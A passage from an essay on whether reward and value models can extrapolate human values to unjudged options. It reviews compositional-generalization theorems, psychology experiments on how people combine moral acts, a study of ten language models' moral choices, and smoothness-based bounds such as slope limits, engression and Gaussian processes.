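Lachapelle and colleagues stress that finding the right hidden variables isn't enough for extrapolation unless the decoder's form is also restricted. A reward model that had correctly separated truthfulness from warmth would still need a rule for combining them.

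The theorem also requires each observation to contain several numbers, at least four even for two balls with one variable each. The pictures contained 12,288 numbers, but a rating is only one. So the method might find the parts of an option from a detailed description of it, but it could not find them from ratings alone. Some combinations of familiar parts may also make no sense. Lachapelle and colleagues have to assume that every recombined picture is possible, but a value model could add up points for solitude and for a happy marriage in the same life.

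### When every step is familiar

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives a condition that is meant to be necessary and sufficient. His example has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The first step of the task checks whether exactly one of the first two inputs is 1, and the second step combines that result with the third input. Training covers all eight combinations of inputs except 100 and 110.

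A network that fits the training data is certain to get both right if it uses the same two steps, its intermediate result differs whenever the true one does, and that result records nothing else. Without the last requirement, a network could record "1 then 0" and "0 then 1" differently, although both mean that exactly one input is 1. In training, "1 then 0" occurs only in 101, so the second step was never trained on that record with a final 0, and its answer for 100 could be anything.

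Li's theorem assumes that every input to every step has already occurred in training. The proof that his condition is necessary assumes that no network can provably generalize unless it meets this premise or an equivalent one, so the necessity half of the result is weaker than it sounds. The premise is also stricter than the one for sprites. In the table of lives, the last step adds the contribution of length to the contribution of company, and nobody has judged a case that combines the contribution of a long life with that of solitude. We can still fill that cell because we know in advance that the step is addition, which presumably counts as one of Li's equivalent conditions.

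### Rules that allow interactions

Additivity is the extreme case of a more general assumption, that only certain interactions exist. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which a set of attributes, such as a combination of treatments, shifts the probabilities of hidden concepts, which produce what we observe. Without further restrictions, we can arbitrarily change such a model's prediction for an unseen attribute without affecting its fit to the data, as with Count and Cap.

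They then assume that an attribute set's effect on the log probability of each concept is a sum of terms, one for each attribute or group of attributes on a fixed list. They prove that if the list includes every subset of each of its members, the data cover every set on the list, and some technical conditions hold, then any two models that agree on the listed sets agree on all combinations of the attributes.

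The same arithmetic works for values. Suppose an option can have attributes A, B and C, and that pairs of them interact but all three together have no additional effect. Write V(AB) for the value of an option with only A and B, and V(none) for one with none of them. Then

V(ABC) = V(AB) + V(AC) + V(BC) − V(A) − V(B) − V(C) + V(none).

The table of lives is the case with two attributes and no interaction. Allowing interactions makes extrapolation more expensive, as the ten features with five levels show:

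| Interactions allowed | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| None | 41 |
| Between two features | 761 |
| Among up to three features | 8,441 |
| Among any number | 9,765,625 |

Judgments of pairs of attributes cannot show whether a three-way interaction exists, because it would have an effect only when all three attributes were present. Including only pairwise interactions is therefore an assumption about exactly the options nobody has judged.

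Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, propose a way to predict some interactions from data in which only one factor varies at a time, such as tests of single drugs. Their method, DExtrI, uses the whole spread of responses instead of just the average. In its simplest form the model is

*Y* = *g*(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + *h*(ε)),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the doses of two drugs, *g* is an unknown curve and ε is random variation. The variation enters before the curve is applied, so it acts like a little more or less of the drug. Some cells given a moderate dose respond as others would to a high one, and their responses reveal what the curve does beyond the doses tested. Once *g* and the weights β₁ and β₂ are known, the formula predicts the response to both drugs together. If *g* is an exponential, for example, each drug multiplies the effect of the other.

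The full model adds a separate effect for each factor and allows several curves. Šola and colleagues prove that data on single factors then determine the distribution of responses for every combination of levels within the ranges tested. The proof needs three demanding assumptions: the random variation can push the effective dose arbitrarily far in both directions, the combined interaction terms always rise with it, and each curve belongs to a particular family built from exponentials.

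In a cancer study with 38 drugs, DExtrI learned from 11,856 measurements of single drugs and predicted 358,560 measurements of combinations. Its average squared error was 1.05, compared with 1.68 for a purely additive network. On a second collection, with 101 drugs, the additive network had the lower error, 0.73 compared with 0.82 for DExtrI. An error of 1 equals the variance of the single-drug measurements, so even the better predictions were rough. The networks also did not enforce all the assumptions of the proof.

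For values, the random variation could be differences between raters. If a sensitive person reacts to a small intrusion on her privacy as others react to a large one, disagreement about a single feature might help predict judgments of combinations. But if raters differ only because some give higher marks than others, the variation enters after the curve and provides no information about the curve's shape further on.

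### More data and more varied data

All of these results assume a combining rule or restrict it. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether a large enough network with enough data would learn the rule on its own. The networks had to recognise two features of an image, such as its colour and shape, when that particular colour and shape had never occurred together in training.

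When each feature had three values and training included six of the nine pairings, accuracy was close to 100% on familiar pairings. On new pairings, accuracy at recognising digits dropped by about 78%, though every collection of images had at least one feature for which accuracy dropped by no more than 17%. In a further test, accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% with up to four times as many training images.

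That further test was unusually hard because each value of one feature appeared with only one value of the other. The two features were therefore perfectly correlated, like animal and background in the pictures of lions and huskies. So the result shows that more data can't make up for a complete lack of variety, but it is weaker evidence about large datasets with some variety.

Adding new pairings to the training data helped much more. When training included under 10% of the possible pairings, the networks did no better than chance on the rest. With between 25% and 75%, accuracy on the unseen pairings reached 60% to 80%, and with more than 75% it exceeded 90% on most of the collections. As variety increased, the networks' internal representation of an image also came closer to a sum of separate parts, one for each feature.

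Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representation were exactly such a sum, and the parts for different values were suitably independent, two pairings per value would be enough to recognise all the others. For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 pairings out of 100. Their networks did not have this structure built in, and needed more than 75% of the pairings to develop a structure close to this.

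They also tested networks that others had trained on very large collections of images, including CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINO, which learned from images alone. These did better than networks trained from scratch. The best recognised some features in new pairings more than 90% of the time, but none was reliable on every feature. All improved when the classifier trained on top of them saw more pairings. Plausible combinations such as "melted apple" are rare or absent even in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images.

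These were image models, and the newest were several years old by 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what current language models can do with values. In the earlier research on language models that Uselis and colleagues cite, some papers report that large models combine skills in new ways, while others find persistent limits. Ram and colleagues describe a similar disagreement about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers fail some tests of compositional generalization and pass others.

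### Applying the theorems to values

Additivity requires much less of the data than latent overlap does. With 20 yes-or-no features per reply, an additive reward model has to learn only 20 weights, so the data don't have to cover all of the roughly one million combinations. The data still have to separate the features. If people judged only long lives with company and short solitary lives, the model could not separate the value of length from the value of company.

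Someone also has to specify the parts, and none of them can be new. In *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025) show that the method fails completely for a new part. They study experiments that switch off genes. They assume that switching off each gene shifts a cell's hidden state by a fixed amount and that these shifts add. Given enough varied experiments, they can predict the effect of any combination of previously tested changes. In one of their examples, switching off a third gene has the same effect as switching off the first two together. Data on the first two genes fully determine the space of hidden states, but the third gene's effect remains unknown because nothing in the data links it to the others.

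They suggest using outside information about how similar the new gene is to those already tested. For values, this would mean judging which familiar things the ability to pass on one's memories resembles, and in what proportions, before anyone has lived with it. A life of 1,000 years poses the same problem, because no one has experienced a life that long, just as the training data lacked some sprite positions.

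The combining rule is the hardest requirement to meet. Wiedemer and colleagues could assume it because they knew how their pictures were made, but they note that in language the rule is usually unknown and has to be learned. The rule for human values is also unknown. Researchers can test addition by asking people to judge the fourth cell in many tables like the one above. If addition predicts their answers, that is a reason to trust it for similar features at similar levels, though a new pair of features could still interact.

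## How people and models judge several acts together

If moral judgment is additive, saving a stranger adds the same amount to a person's record whatever else is on it. Psychologists have tested claims like this since the 1960s by asking people to judge several acts, or several facts about a person, at once. More recent tests use millions of choices from an online game or choices made by language models.

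### Testing addition with rankings

Ratings are an awkward basis for such a test because people may not treat every step on a scale as the same size. An apparent interaction between two features could come from the scale rather than from people's values. For example, multiplying positive numbers looks like an interaction, but becomes addition if we replace each number with its logarithm.

In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to test whether the values of separate features add up, using only rankings of the options. One condition is independence, which means that a feature two options share can't affect which of them is better. If a long life is better than a short one when both have company, it must also be better when both are solitary.

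The other condition, double cancellation, needs at least three levels of each feature. Suppose someone ranks nine lives from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| | Solitary | Some company | Much company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short life | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Medium life | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Long life | 4 | 8 | 9 |

This ranking satisfies independence, since the numbers rise along every row and down every column. But no additive scores can produce it. A medium solitary life (3) ranks above a short life with some company (2), so going from short to medium must add more than going from solitary to some company. A long life with some company (8) ranks above a medium life with much company (7), so going from medium to long must add more than going from some company to much. Together, these imply that going from short to long must add more than going from solitary to much company. A long solitary life should therefore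 rank above a short life with much company, but it ranks lower (4 against 5).

Rescaling cannot fix this, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Luce and Tukey also proved that, conversely, if a ranking passes these tests and some technical conditions hold, including that the features can vary finely enough, then additive scores exist and are unique apart from their zero points and unit.

### The pull of the worse deed

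Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, asked students in Los Angeles questions like how wrong it is to pocket a waitress's tip and also poison a neighbour's dog. First, 81 students rated 16 bad acts one at a time on a nine-point scale. With the scale reversed so that low numbers are worse, the average ratings ranged from 8.8 for keeping a coin found in a phone booth to 2.0 for poisoning the dog. Another 100 students then rated 25 pairs of acts, and 38 more rated 64 pairs twice each.

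Changing the second act made a large difference to the overall judgment when the first act was mild, and a smaller difference when the first act was very bad. In the first experiment, 85 of the 100 students showed this pattern. If people added or averaged, the change would make the same difference whatever the first act was. The students' overall judgments were closer to the worse act than an average would be.

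Birnbaum checked whether the interaction arose because students ran out of room at the bottom of the scale. He left out every pair that contained either of the two worst acts, relabelled the scale in the second experiment to leave more room for serious wrongs, and rescaled the ratings mathematically. The interaction remained each time. However, the rescaling assumed that people rate a pair of equally bad acts at their average, which is plausible but is part of what was being tested.

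Despite the interaction, the additive model's predictions correlated at 0.94 and 0.95 with the ratings in the two experiments, so it explained about 88% and 91% of the variance. Birnbaum points out that any model in which each act counts would do well on this measure.

The sum of two acts' values can predict a judge's verdicts well even if the judge does not add them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a judge considers only the worse of two acts. If the acts' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and paired at random, their sum still explains 75% of the variance in the verdicts. The best linear prediction is half the sum minus 16.7. This is close for most pairs, but for a person with one act worth 100 and one worth 0, it predicts 33 when the judge's verdict is 0.

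Birnbaum's alternative, a range model, adds a penalty that grows with the gap between the two acts relative to their average. It had less than half the squared error of the additive model, and the penalty was similar in size in both experiments. He suggested that people rely more on the serious wrong because they are surer how bad it is than how bad a minor one is. They may also give it more weight because it calls for punishment, or because serious wrongs are rarer and reveal more about a person.

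Dwight Riskey and Birnbaum extended the research to mixtures of good and bad deeds in 1974. According to *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Riskey and Birnbaum found that the worst deed dominates and good deeds only partly make up for it. The paper also cites a 2021 study by Samuel Johnson and Jaye Ahn, in which a larger good act offset a wrong only slightly more than a smaller good act did.

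### Adding and averaging

When each person has done two acts, adding and averaging the acts' values give the same ranking, since the average is half the sum. The rankings can differ when people have done different numbers of acts. If saving a life is worth 10 and returning a wallet is worth 2, someone who has done both has a total of 12 but an average of 6. Judges who average would therefore rate this person below someone who had only saved a life, while judges who add would rate them higher.

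Something like this happens with consumer goods. In a 1998 experiment by Christopher Hsee, people were willing to pay about $33 for a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces. Others saw the same 24 pieces plus 16 more, nine of them broken, and were willing to pay about $23, even though their set had seven more usable pieces. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar experiment in which people rated an excellent bed higher than others rated the same bed with a moderately good chest.

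In these results, people may have taken an odd chest or a broken saucer as evidence about the rest of the set. *Averaging processes in ratings and choices based on numerical information* (1974) avoids this problem by using prices. It reports that when people rated grocery stores from samples of their prices, adding neutral prices to good or bad ones made the ratings less extreme. If people had been adding up the values of the prices, the neutral ones should have made no difference.

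People can follow different rules depending on how they are asked. When Hsee showed people the two dinnerware sets together, they valued the larger one slightly more. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues found a comparable shift in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, using two dilemmas about causing harm to save lives. People who considered the dilemmas together no longer distinguished them by whether the harm was intended, and tended to favour acting in both or in neither. So a value model trained on separate ratings might learn a different combining rule from one trained on comparisons, even with the same raters and options.

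### When the value of an act depends on its setting

So far we have assumed that each act has one value, and asked how people combine these values. Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *Moral contamination*, found that the value people give a good act depends on who performs it. Their participants read about a man who runs into a burning building on impulse to save a child's kitten, and rated how moral this was from 1 to 7. In the first study, of 68 people, the average rating was 6.2 when they knew nothing else about him, 6.5 when he worked for a charity that helps homeless people, and 5.4 when he was a serial rapist.

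In a later version with 314 people, the averages were 5.9 for the unknown man and 5.4 for the rapist, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Of the participants who read about the rapist, 84% thought he had no hidden motive, and the effect remained when Protzko and Schooler left out those who suspected one.

They then gave 1,512 people stories that combined one of six backgrounds with one of four good acts. Telling people that the man talks in the theatre had no detectable effect on how much credit they gave him. But for three of the acts (giving a homeless person a penny, holding a door open, and chasing a purse snatcher), credit tended to fall as his background got worse. Pulling a child out of the path of a car received almost full credit whatever his background, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

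The participants may have been expressing their opinion of the man rather than of the act. Protzko and Schooler gave some of them space to write down other thoughts, which had removed this kind of confusion in earlier research. They detected no change in the effect, but with 162 participants they could have missed a moderate one.

They found no opposite effect for bad acts. A man who deliberately shoved a child to the ground got about the same blame whether he was a volunteer, a rapist or a stranger. Each version had only about 34 participants, so a small effect is still possible.

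Sattler, Dubljević and Racine (2023), in *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, gave 1,349 employed people in Germany a story about teamwork and drug use. They varied the person's intentions, the deed, and its consequences. The deed's effect on participants' judgments depended on the intentions and the consequences.

People also differ in how they combine such information. Forsyth (1985), in *Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment*, found that an unequally weighted average described the judgments of people who scored high on idealism. These people gave less credit for following a moral norm when the result was extremely bad.

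In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), Morlat, Nahon and colleagues built COMETH, a model that learns how context changes the judgment of an act. They wrote 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying for personal gain, stealing and illegal protest. Each of 101 participants responded to 50 scenarios with blame, support or a neutral answer. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night. About 59% supported him and 18% blamed him.

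For each action, COMETH groups scenarios that drew similar answers. A language model then lists the features that distinguish the groups, such as explicit consent in cases of euthanasia, and COMETH learns a weight for each feature. To predict the answer to a scenario, it uses these weights to find the most likely group. Its predictions matched the majority answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when Morlat and colleagues asked the same language models to judge the scenarios directly.

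The comparison makes COMETH look somewhat better than it is, because the direct method was a weak baseline. It was right no more often than random guessing among the three possible answers, and its accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. The COMETH result still suggests that judgments of familiar actions in varied settings follow patterns that a fairly simple model can learn. But COMETH learns separate groups and weights for each of the six actions, so it has none for a new action.

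### Interactions in the Moral Machine

In the Moral Machine, an online game, players chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't avoid killing someone. Awad, who also led the study of trolley dilemmas across countries, ran the game with other colleagues. They collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. The possible victims were 20 types of character, including a girl, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog.

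Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their basic model assigns each side the value

V(side) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + Σₘ λₘ*f*ₘ.

Here *l*ᵢ is the number of characters of type *i* on that side, and *u*ᵢ is the value of one such character. The second sum covers two principles, one against making the car swerve and one against sparing people who cross illegally. Each *f*ₘ is 1 if the principle applies and 0 if it doesn't, and λₘ is its weight. The difference between the two sides' totals determines the probability of each choice, as in the Bradley-Terry rule.

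They also trained a neural network on the same decisions without assuming addition. They found the cases where its predictions differed most from the basic model's, identified what those cases had in common, and added that to the model as a new term. They compared the basic model with the network rather than with the raw data because the largest gaps between the model and the data were often noise. For example, in one dilemma, 99% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats, while in 44 similar dilemmas at most 26% did.

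| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The two principles only | 63.0% |
| Sum of the characters' values only | 71.9% |
| Both (the basic model) | 75.6% |
| Basic model with six types of contrast, such as human against animal | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts and combinations of up to three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

All the extra terms together improved accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, but the basic additive model was badly wrong about some types of dilemma. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) gives the example of a car heading for a man who is crossing illegally, when it could swerve and kill a cat that is crossing legally. The additive model predicted that 69% of people would save the cat, but only 31% did. The network predicted 27%. In the additive model, the penalties for crossing illegally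 and for swerving added up to more than the difference in value between a man and a cat. Most people apparently gave more weight to the man being human than to both penalties together.

Agrawal and colleagues confirmed three other interactions in new experiments that they registered in advance:

- The priority of humans over animals mostly did not extend to criminals. When people chose between a human and a dog, they saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans.
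- Under the basic model, adding a woman to each side of a choice between a girl and an old woman should change nothing. In the original data it did reduce support for the girl's side if that side was crossing illegally, as if people excused a child for this but not an adult. The new experiment found the expected difference in three of four comparisons.
- When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for the person whom people valued less, such as a man rather than a woman, they treated that person almost like someone crossing illegally. If it was heading for the person they valued more, they gave that person the benefit of the doubt.

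The second result depends on how one defines the parts. A model could account for it by addition alone if it gave an adult crossing illegally a lower value than an adult crossing legally.

### Ten language models

Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question about language models. Their test, Moral Composition Arena, covers 229 acts that concern care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. A model repeatedly sees two people, each described by one act, and has to choose the morally better one. These choices give each act an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Elo ratings follow the Bradley-Terry rule on a different scale, where a 35-point lead means a 55% chance of being chosen.

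Zhang and colleagues then picked 20 of the acts, one for each of the five moral concerns at each of four levels: extreme virtue, minor virtue, minor wrong and extreme wrong. They paired acts from different concerns to make 160 profiles, each describing a person by two acts. Each model compared profiles in the same way, so every profile also got an Elo rating. Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made 29,134 choices in all.

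On average, the sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variance in the profiles' ratings. But profiles with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong scored 35 points higher than profiles with two minor virtues, although their summed ratings were almost the same (2,119 and 2,120). They scored higher in all ten models. Profiles with two minor wrongs also scored higher than profiles with an extreme wrong and a minor virtue, though the sums were less closely matched.

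Some of the labels are debatable. For example, volunteering to treat highly contagious patients during a deadly epidemic was labelled a minor virtue. But the difference was 37 points when Zhang and colleagues regrouped the profiles using the median ratings of three human annotators. The 95% interval for the original figure, 24.5 to 43 points, accounts for noise in the models' choices but not for the selection of acts. With only 20 acts, a different selection could have produced a noticeably different figure.

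The models could still be adding values if the ratings understate how extreme some acts are. Suppose an extreme virtue is rated 1,300, a minor wrong 820, and two minor virtues 1,060 each, so both pairs sum to 2,120. If the extreme virtue is really worth 1,335 to the model, adding the true values would put that profile 35 points ahead. If the ratings also understate how bad very bad acts are, that could explain the result for wrongs. Zhang and colleagues allowed a profile's rating to be a curved function of the summed ratings, and the premium hardly changed, but this doesn't rescale the individual acts. They also left out acts that had won or lost every comparison, since their ratings may understate how extreme they are, and the premium rose to 43 points. Testing double cancellation on the models' choices between profiles would be a more direct check, because it doesn't depend on the ratings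 of single acts.

Either way, a developer who has only the single ratings would put some profiles in the wrong order by adding them, and would need judgments of pairs to discover this.

People may not share the models' preference. Zhang and colleagues gave 25 participants ten of the comparisons. In five, one profile had a much higher summed rating, and people agreed with the models in 91% of their choices. The other five compared a profile containing an extreme virtue and a minor wrong with one containing two minor virtues. Here people agreed with the models in 62% of their choices (95% interval 49% to 76%), so they may have been evenly split. All ten models favoured the same profile in each of these comparisons. If a developer replaced human raters with language models, the labels could show a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

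### What a better rule costs

None of this counts against compositionality. Birnbaum's range model still calculates the value of a pair from the values of its acts, and the improved model of the Moral Machine is still a sum, with extra terms for certain combinations. But as with the ten features earlier, allowing more interactions requires more data.

For the 229 acts in Moral Composition Arena, an additive rule needs 229 numbers, one for each act's value. A range model needs one more, for the size of the penalty. A weighted average needs roughly twice as many as the additive rule, since each act has a weight as well as a value. A rule with a separate adjustment for every pair needs 26,335. To fit a weighted average, researchers can estimate the values from ratings of acts alone, but they also need ratings of combinations to estimate the relative weights.

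So a richer rule can be easy to fit if its form is known. Birnbaum's extra term worked in both of his experiments, but he chose it after similar interactions had appeared in earlier studies. He also considered a weighted average in which an act's weight depends on how bad it is. This fitted the first experiment as well as the range model did but the second less well, and he thought the existing data could not clearly distinguish the two approaches. Their predictions could still differ for acts much worse than the ones he tested.

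Finding the form of the rule can itself take a lot of data. The Moral Machine has more than 11,000 possible three-way interactions, and some of the contrasts that improved the model involve many more than three features. Agrawal and colleagues found these contrasts with the help of a neural network that outperformed the simple models only after training on more than about 100,000 decisions. With a smaller study, they would have had little reason to look beyond an additive model, even though it would still have been wrong about the man and the cat.

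## Bounding the value of more extreme options by smoothness

A combining rule can value new combinations of familiar parts, but when an option contains more of something than anyone has judged, we also need an assumption about how value changes as the amount grows. Pfister and Bühlmann propose a cautious assumption that a function's slope outside the range of the data stays between its lowest and highest slopes inside that range.

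### Bounds from observed slopes

Suppose people have judged amounts of some good from 0 to 1. An amount of 1 is worth 1 point, and between 0 and 1 the slope of the value function V varied from 0.5 to 2 points per unit. If the slope stays within those limits, then for any larger amount *x*

1 + 0.5(*x* − 1) ≤ V(*x*) ≤ 1 + 2(*x* − 1).

This is the first-order bound. The table compares several amounts with a rival option worth 10 points.

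| Amount | Lowest value | Highest value | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 2 | The rival |
| 11 | 6 | 21 | Undecided |
| 20 | 10.5 | 39 | The larger amount |

When options have several features, the method starts from each judged option, applies the lowest and highest slopes observed in the direction of the new option, and keeps the tightest limits. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that some functions satisfying the assumption come arbitrarily close to both limits, so narrowing the range requires a further assumption.

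They also prove that the prediction with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint of the range. For an amount of 11, the midpoint is 13.5. A value model that gave only this number would rank the option above the rival, although the range does not settle which is better. Pfister and Bühlmann suggest dividing the width of the range by the typical random error in a single observation, and being careful when the result is above 1. If that error is one point, the result is 0.75 for an amount of 1.5 and 15 for an amount of 11.

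The last row of the table relies on the lower limit. More was always better within the support, so the assumption implies that more is always better outside it too, which rules out satiation. In the example of Count and Cap, each year of life up to 100 added exactly one point. The lowest and highest slopes are therefore both 1, the two limits coincide, and a life of 1,000 years is worth exactly 1,000 points. So the assumption eliminates Cap, as linearity did, with no better justification. Someone who thinks satiation is possible could set the lowest slope to zero, but that choice would be based on her own judgement rather than the data.

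Pfister and Bühlmann tested their bounds on two real datasets. In one they predicted a tree's foliage from the area of its crown, and in the other a shellfish's age from its measurements. They sorted each dataset by size, divided it into eight groups, and predicted each group from the other seven. Standard methods gave ranges meant to contain 80% of cases, but in some groups they contained fewer. The bounds corrected this, but their ranges were sometimes too wide. Pfister and Bühlmann find this encouraging but call their assumption "uncheckable". Its success with trees and shellfish is little reason to expect it to hold for human values.

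### What higher orders add

A second-order bound limits the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes, instead of the slope itself. Suppose each extra unit was worth less than the one before, so that the slope fell from 2 at an amount of 0 to 0.5 at an amount of 1, and that the curvature was always between −2 and −1. If the curvature stays within those limits, then

1 + 0.5(*x* − 1) − (*x* − 1)² ≤ V(*x*) ≤ 1 + 0.5(*x* − 1) − 0.5(*x* − 1)².

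| Amount | First-order range | Second-order range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 to 2 | 1 to 1.125 |
| 11 | 6 to 21 | −94 to −44 |

The second-order range is narrower close to the support and wider far from it, because its width grows with the square of the distance. The two ranges do not overlap, although they use the same judgments. The first-order assumption implies that the slope never falls below 0.5, and the second-order assumption implies that it keeps falling by at least 1 per unit. If value levelled off, as it might for someone who has had enough, both assumptions would be false. Higher orders therefore replace the first-order assumption with a different one rather than refining its bound, and the data don't show which to choose.

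### Assumptions that give one answer

In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) compare assumptions by how much two functions that satisfy them can differ at a distance δ outside the support, given that the functions agree everywhere on it. Two linear functions cannot differ at all. If we know only that the slope is never steeper than *L* in either direction, they can differ by up to 2*L*δ. With *L* = 2, that is 2 points at an amount of 1.5 (δ = 0.5) and 40 points at an amount of 11 (δ = 10). If we know only that the functions always rise, there is no limit on how much they can differ.

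Engression, the method they propose, can give one answer for a rising curve without assuming a formula for it. Like DExtrI, the method for drug combinations, it relies on random variation that enters before the curve is applied:

*Y* = *g*(*x* + η).

For example, if η reflects how sensitive a rater is, a sensitive rater told that a life would last 100 years might respond as a typical one would to 120. Shen and Meinshausen prove that if η never exceeds some maximum, engression with unlimited data recovers the curve up to that distance past the support. In the example above, a maximum of 0.5 would determine the typical rater's value for an amount of 1.5. It would hardly help with an amount of 11, where the range of possible values would shrink only from 20 points wide to 19 if the slope can be anything from 0 to 2.

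If the variation has no maximum, engression can in theory recover the whole curve, but a real dataset contains few extremely sensitive raters. In a test on air-quality data, Shen and Meinshausen trained models on the lowest quarter of one pollutant's readings to predict another pollutant. Engression's predictions stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range and then began to diverge, while ordinary networks of the same design gave wildly different predictions as soon as the inputs left that range.

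The assumption about η fails if raters differ only in how generously they mark, but engression still gives a single prediction. In a simple case with a curved function and observations at two points, Shen and Meinshausen prove that this prediction approaches a straight line. They consider this a useful fallback. It is better than an arbitrary guess, but someone who saw only the prediction could not tell that it came from the fallback.

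### Gaussian processes and the smoothness scale

In 2005 Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced a way to learn from comparisons using a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over value functions. Before seeing any data, the model treats the values of any set of options as draws from a joint bell curve. Options that are close together have highly correlated values. A common choice for the correlation between the values of *x* and *x′* is

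exp(−(*x* − *x′*)² / 2ℓ²).

The number ℓ is the length scale. If ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.88 for options half a unit apart, 0.14 for options two units apart, and practically zero for options ten units apart.

Developers usually choose the ℓ that makes the recorded comparisons most probable, averaged over all the functions the prior allows. The best scale is often an intermediate one, because a very short scale allows so many patterns of choices that it gives each a low probability, and a very long scale can't fit values that change quickly. But all the evidence for the chosen scale comes from the support. If value changes gently among ordinary lives and sharply among lives of more than 200 years, the chosen scale will be too long for the longer lives.

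Far from the data, the correlations vanish and the model reverts to its prior. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, ℓ is 1, and the only data point is that an amount of 1 is worth 1 point. The model's best estimate for an amount of 1.5 is 0.88. For an amount of 11, its best estimate is 0, with a 95% range from about −10 to 10, so it assigns a probability of about 98% to a rival worth 10 being better. The slope bounds put the value of that amount between 6 and 21, so under them either option could be better.

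The model's confidence comes from a mean and a standard deviation that describe options in general, and nobody has shown that they describe extreme ones. Its uncertainty is still useful because it grows with distance from the data, and a system can use it to decide when to ask a person. A developer who doesn't want predictions to revert to zero can build in a rising trend instead, but then the trend determines the value of extreme options, as it does under linearity.

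### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity.

These answers are almost flat, so in one sense they are very smooth. But if people would pay nothing to save no birds, the first 2,000 birds are worth four cents each and the last 180,000 about one two-hundredth of a cent each. Nearly all the change in value happens at the very beginning. Suppose we ignore sampling error and use the average slopes between these figures to bound what people would pay to save two million birds. The answer depends on what we count as a slope:

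| Slopes used | Range for 2,000,000 birds |
|---|---|
| Dollars per bird, from 2,000 birds up | −$112 to $188 |
| Dollars per bird, from zero birds up | −$112 to $72,088 |
| Dollars per tenfold increase, from 2,000 birds up | $86 to $98 |

The negative limit comes from the drop from $80 to $78, which is probably noise.

Researchers disagree about what the study shows. Kahneman and others suggested that people picture one oil-soaked bird and name a sum that matches their feelings about it, so the number of birds hardly matters. Economists who defend such surveys replied that the three versions also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which may have made them all seem small. The economist Richard Carson reviewed more than 30 tests in 1997 and reported that in most of them people would pay more for a larger amount of the good. Desvousges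 and others answered that people might pay slightly more but still not enough more.

More recent results are mixed too. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reported four experiments in which people were not willing to donate more to help larger groups, even when the researchers asked about one person first and then worked up to the whole group. In a fifth experiment, which used a format like that of the economists' surveys, the amounts increased with group size.

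A value model should continue a flat curve if the curve reflects what people value. But the curve may be flat only because people find large numbers hard to imagine, in which case continuing it would extend a mistake to much larger numbers, where it would matter more. Many people who see 2,000 and 200,000 birds side by side would probably say that the larger number matters far more. A model trained on answers about each number separately would not learn this, however smooth its function was.

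### Protected values and thresholds

In 1997, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything else, by asking about acts such as destroying natural forests. Many participants said that some acts were wrong however large the benefits. Some also said that allowing a given amount of harm was as wrong as allowing twice as much. On that view, value drops suddenly when the harm begins and then stays flat, which resembles an extreme form of the answers about birds.

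Suppose someone refuses to trade forest for money, so she always prefers the option with more forest, however small the difference, and considers money only to break ties. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no assignment of numbers can represent this ranking if the amounts of forest and money can both vary continuously. So a reward model, which has to give each option a number, can only approximate her values.

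People may hold protected values less strictly than they claim. In 2000 Baron and Sarah Leshner reported that many people accepted a trade-off after thinking of counterexamples to their own rule, or when the harm was small and unlikely compared with the benefit. This could mean that protected values are ordinary values that are very large. But people may also give way under questioning without changing their minds, and a developer who assumes smoothness has already assumed that a large enough benefit would overcome any refusal.

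The first-order bound can fail at a threshold even when people accept trade-offs. In the fishing study, the lake could support seven users of the new hook, and more would kill off the fish. If people had judged only cases with up to seven users and found each additional user harmless, the observed slope would be zero, and the bound would imply that an eighth user is harmless too. A causal model of the lake would reveal the threshold.

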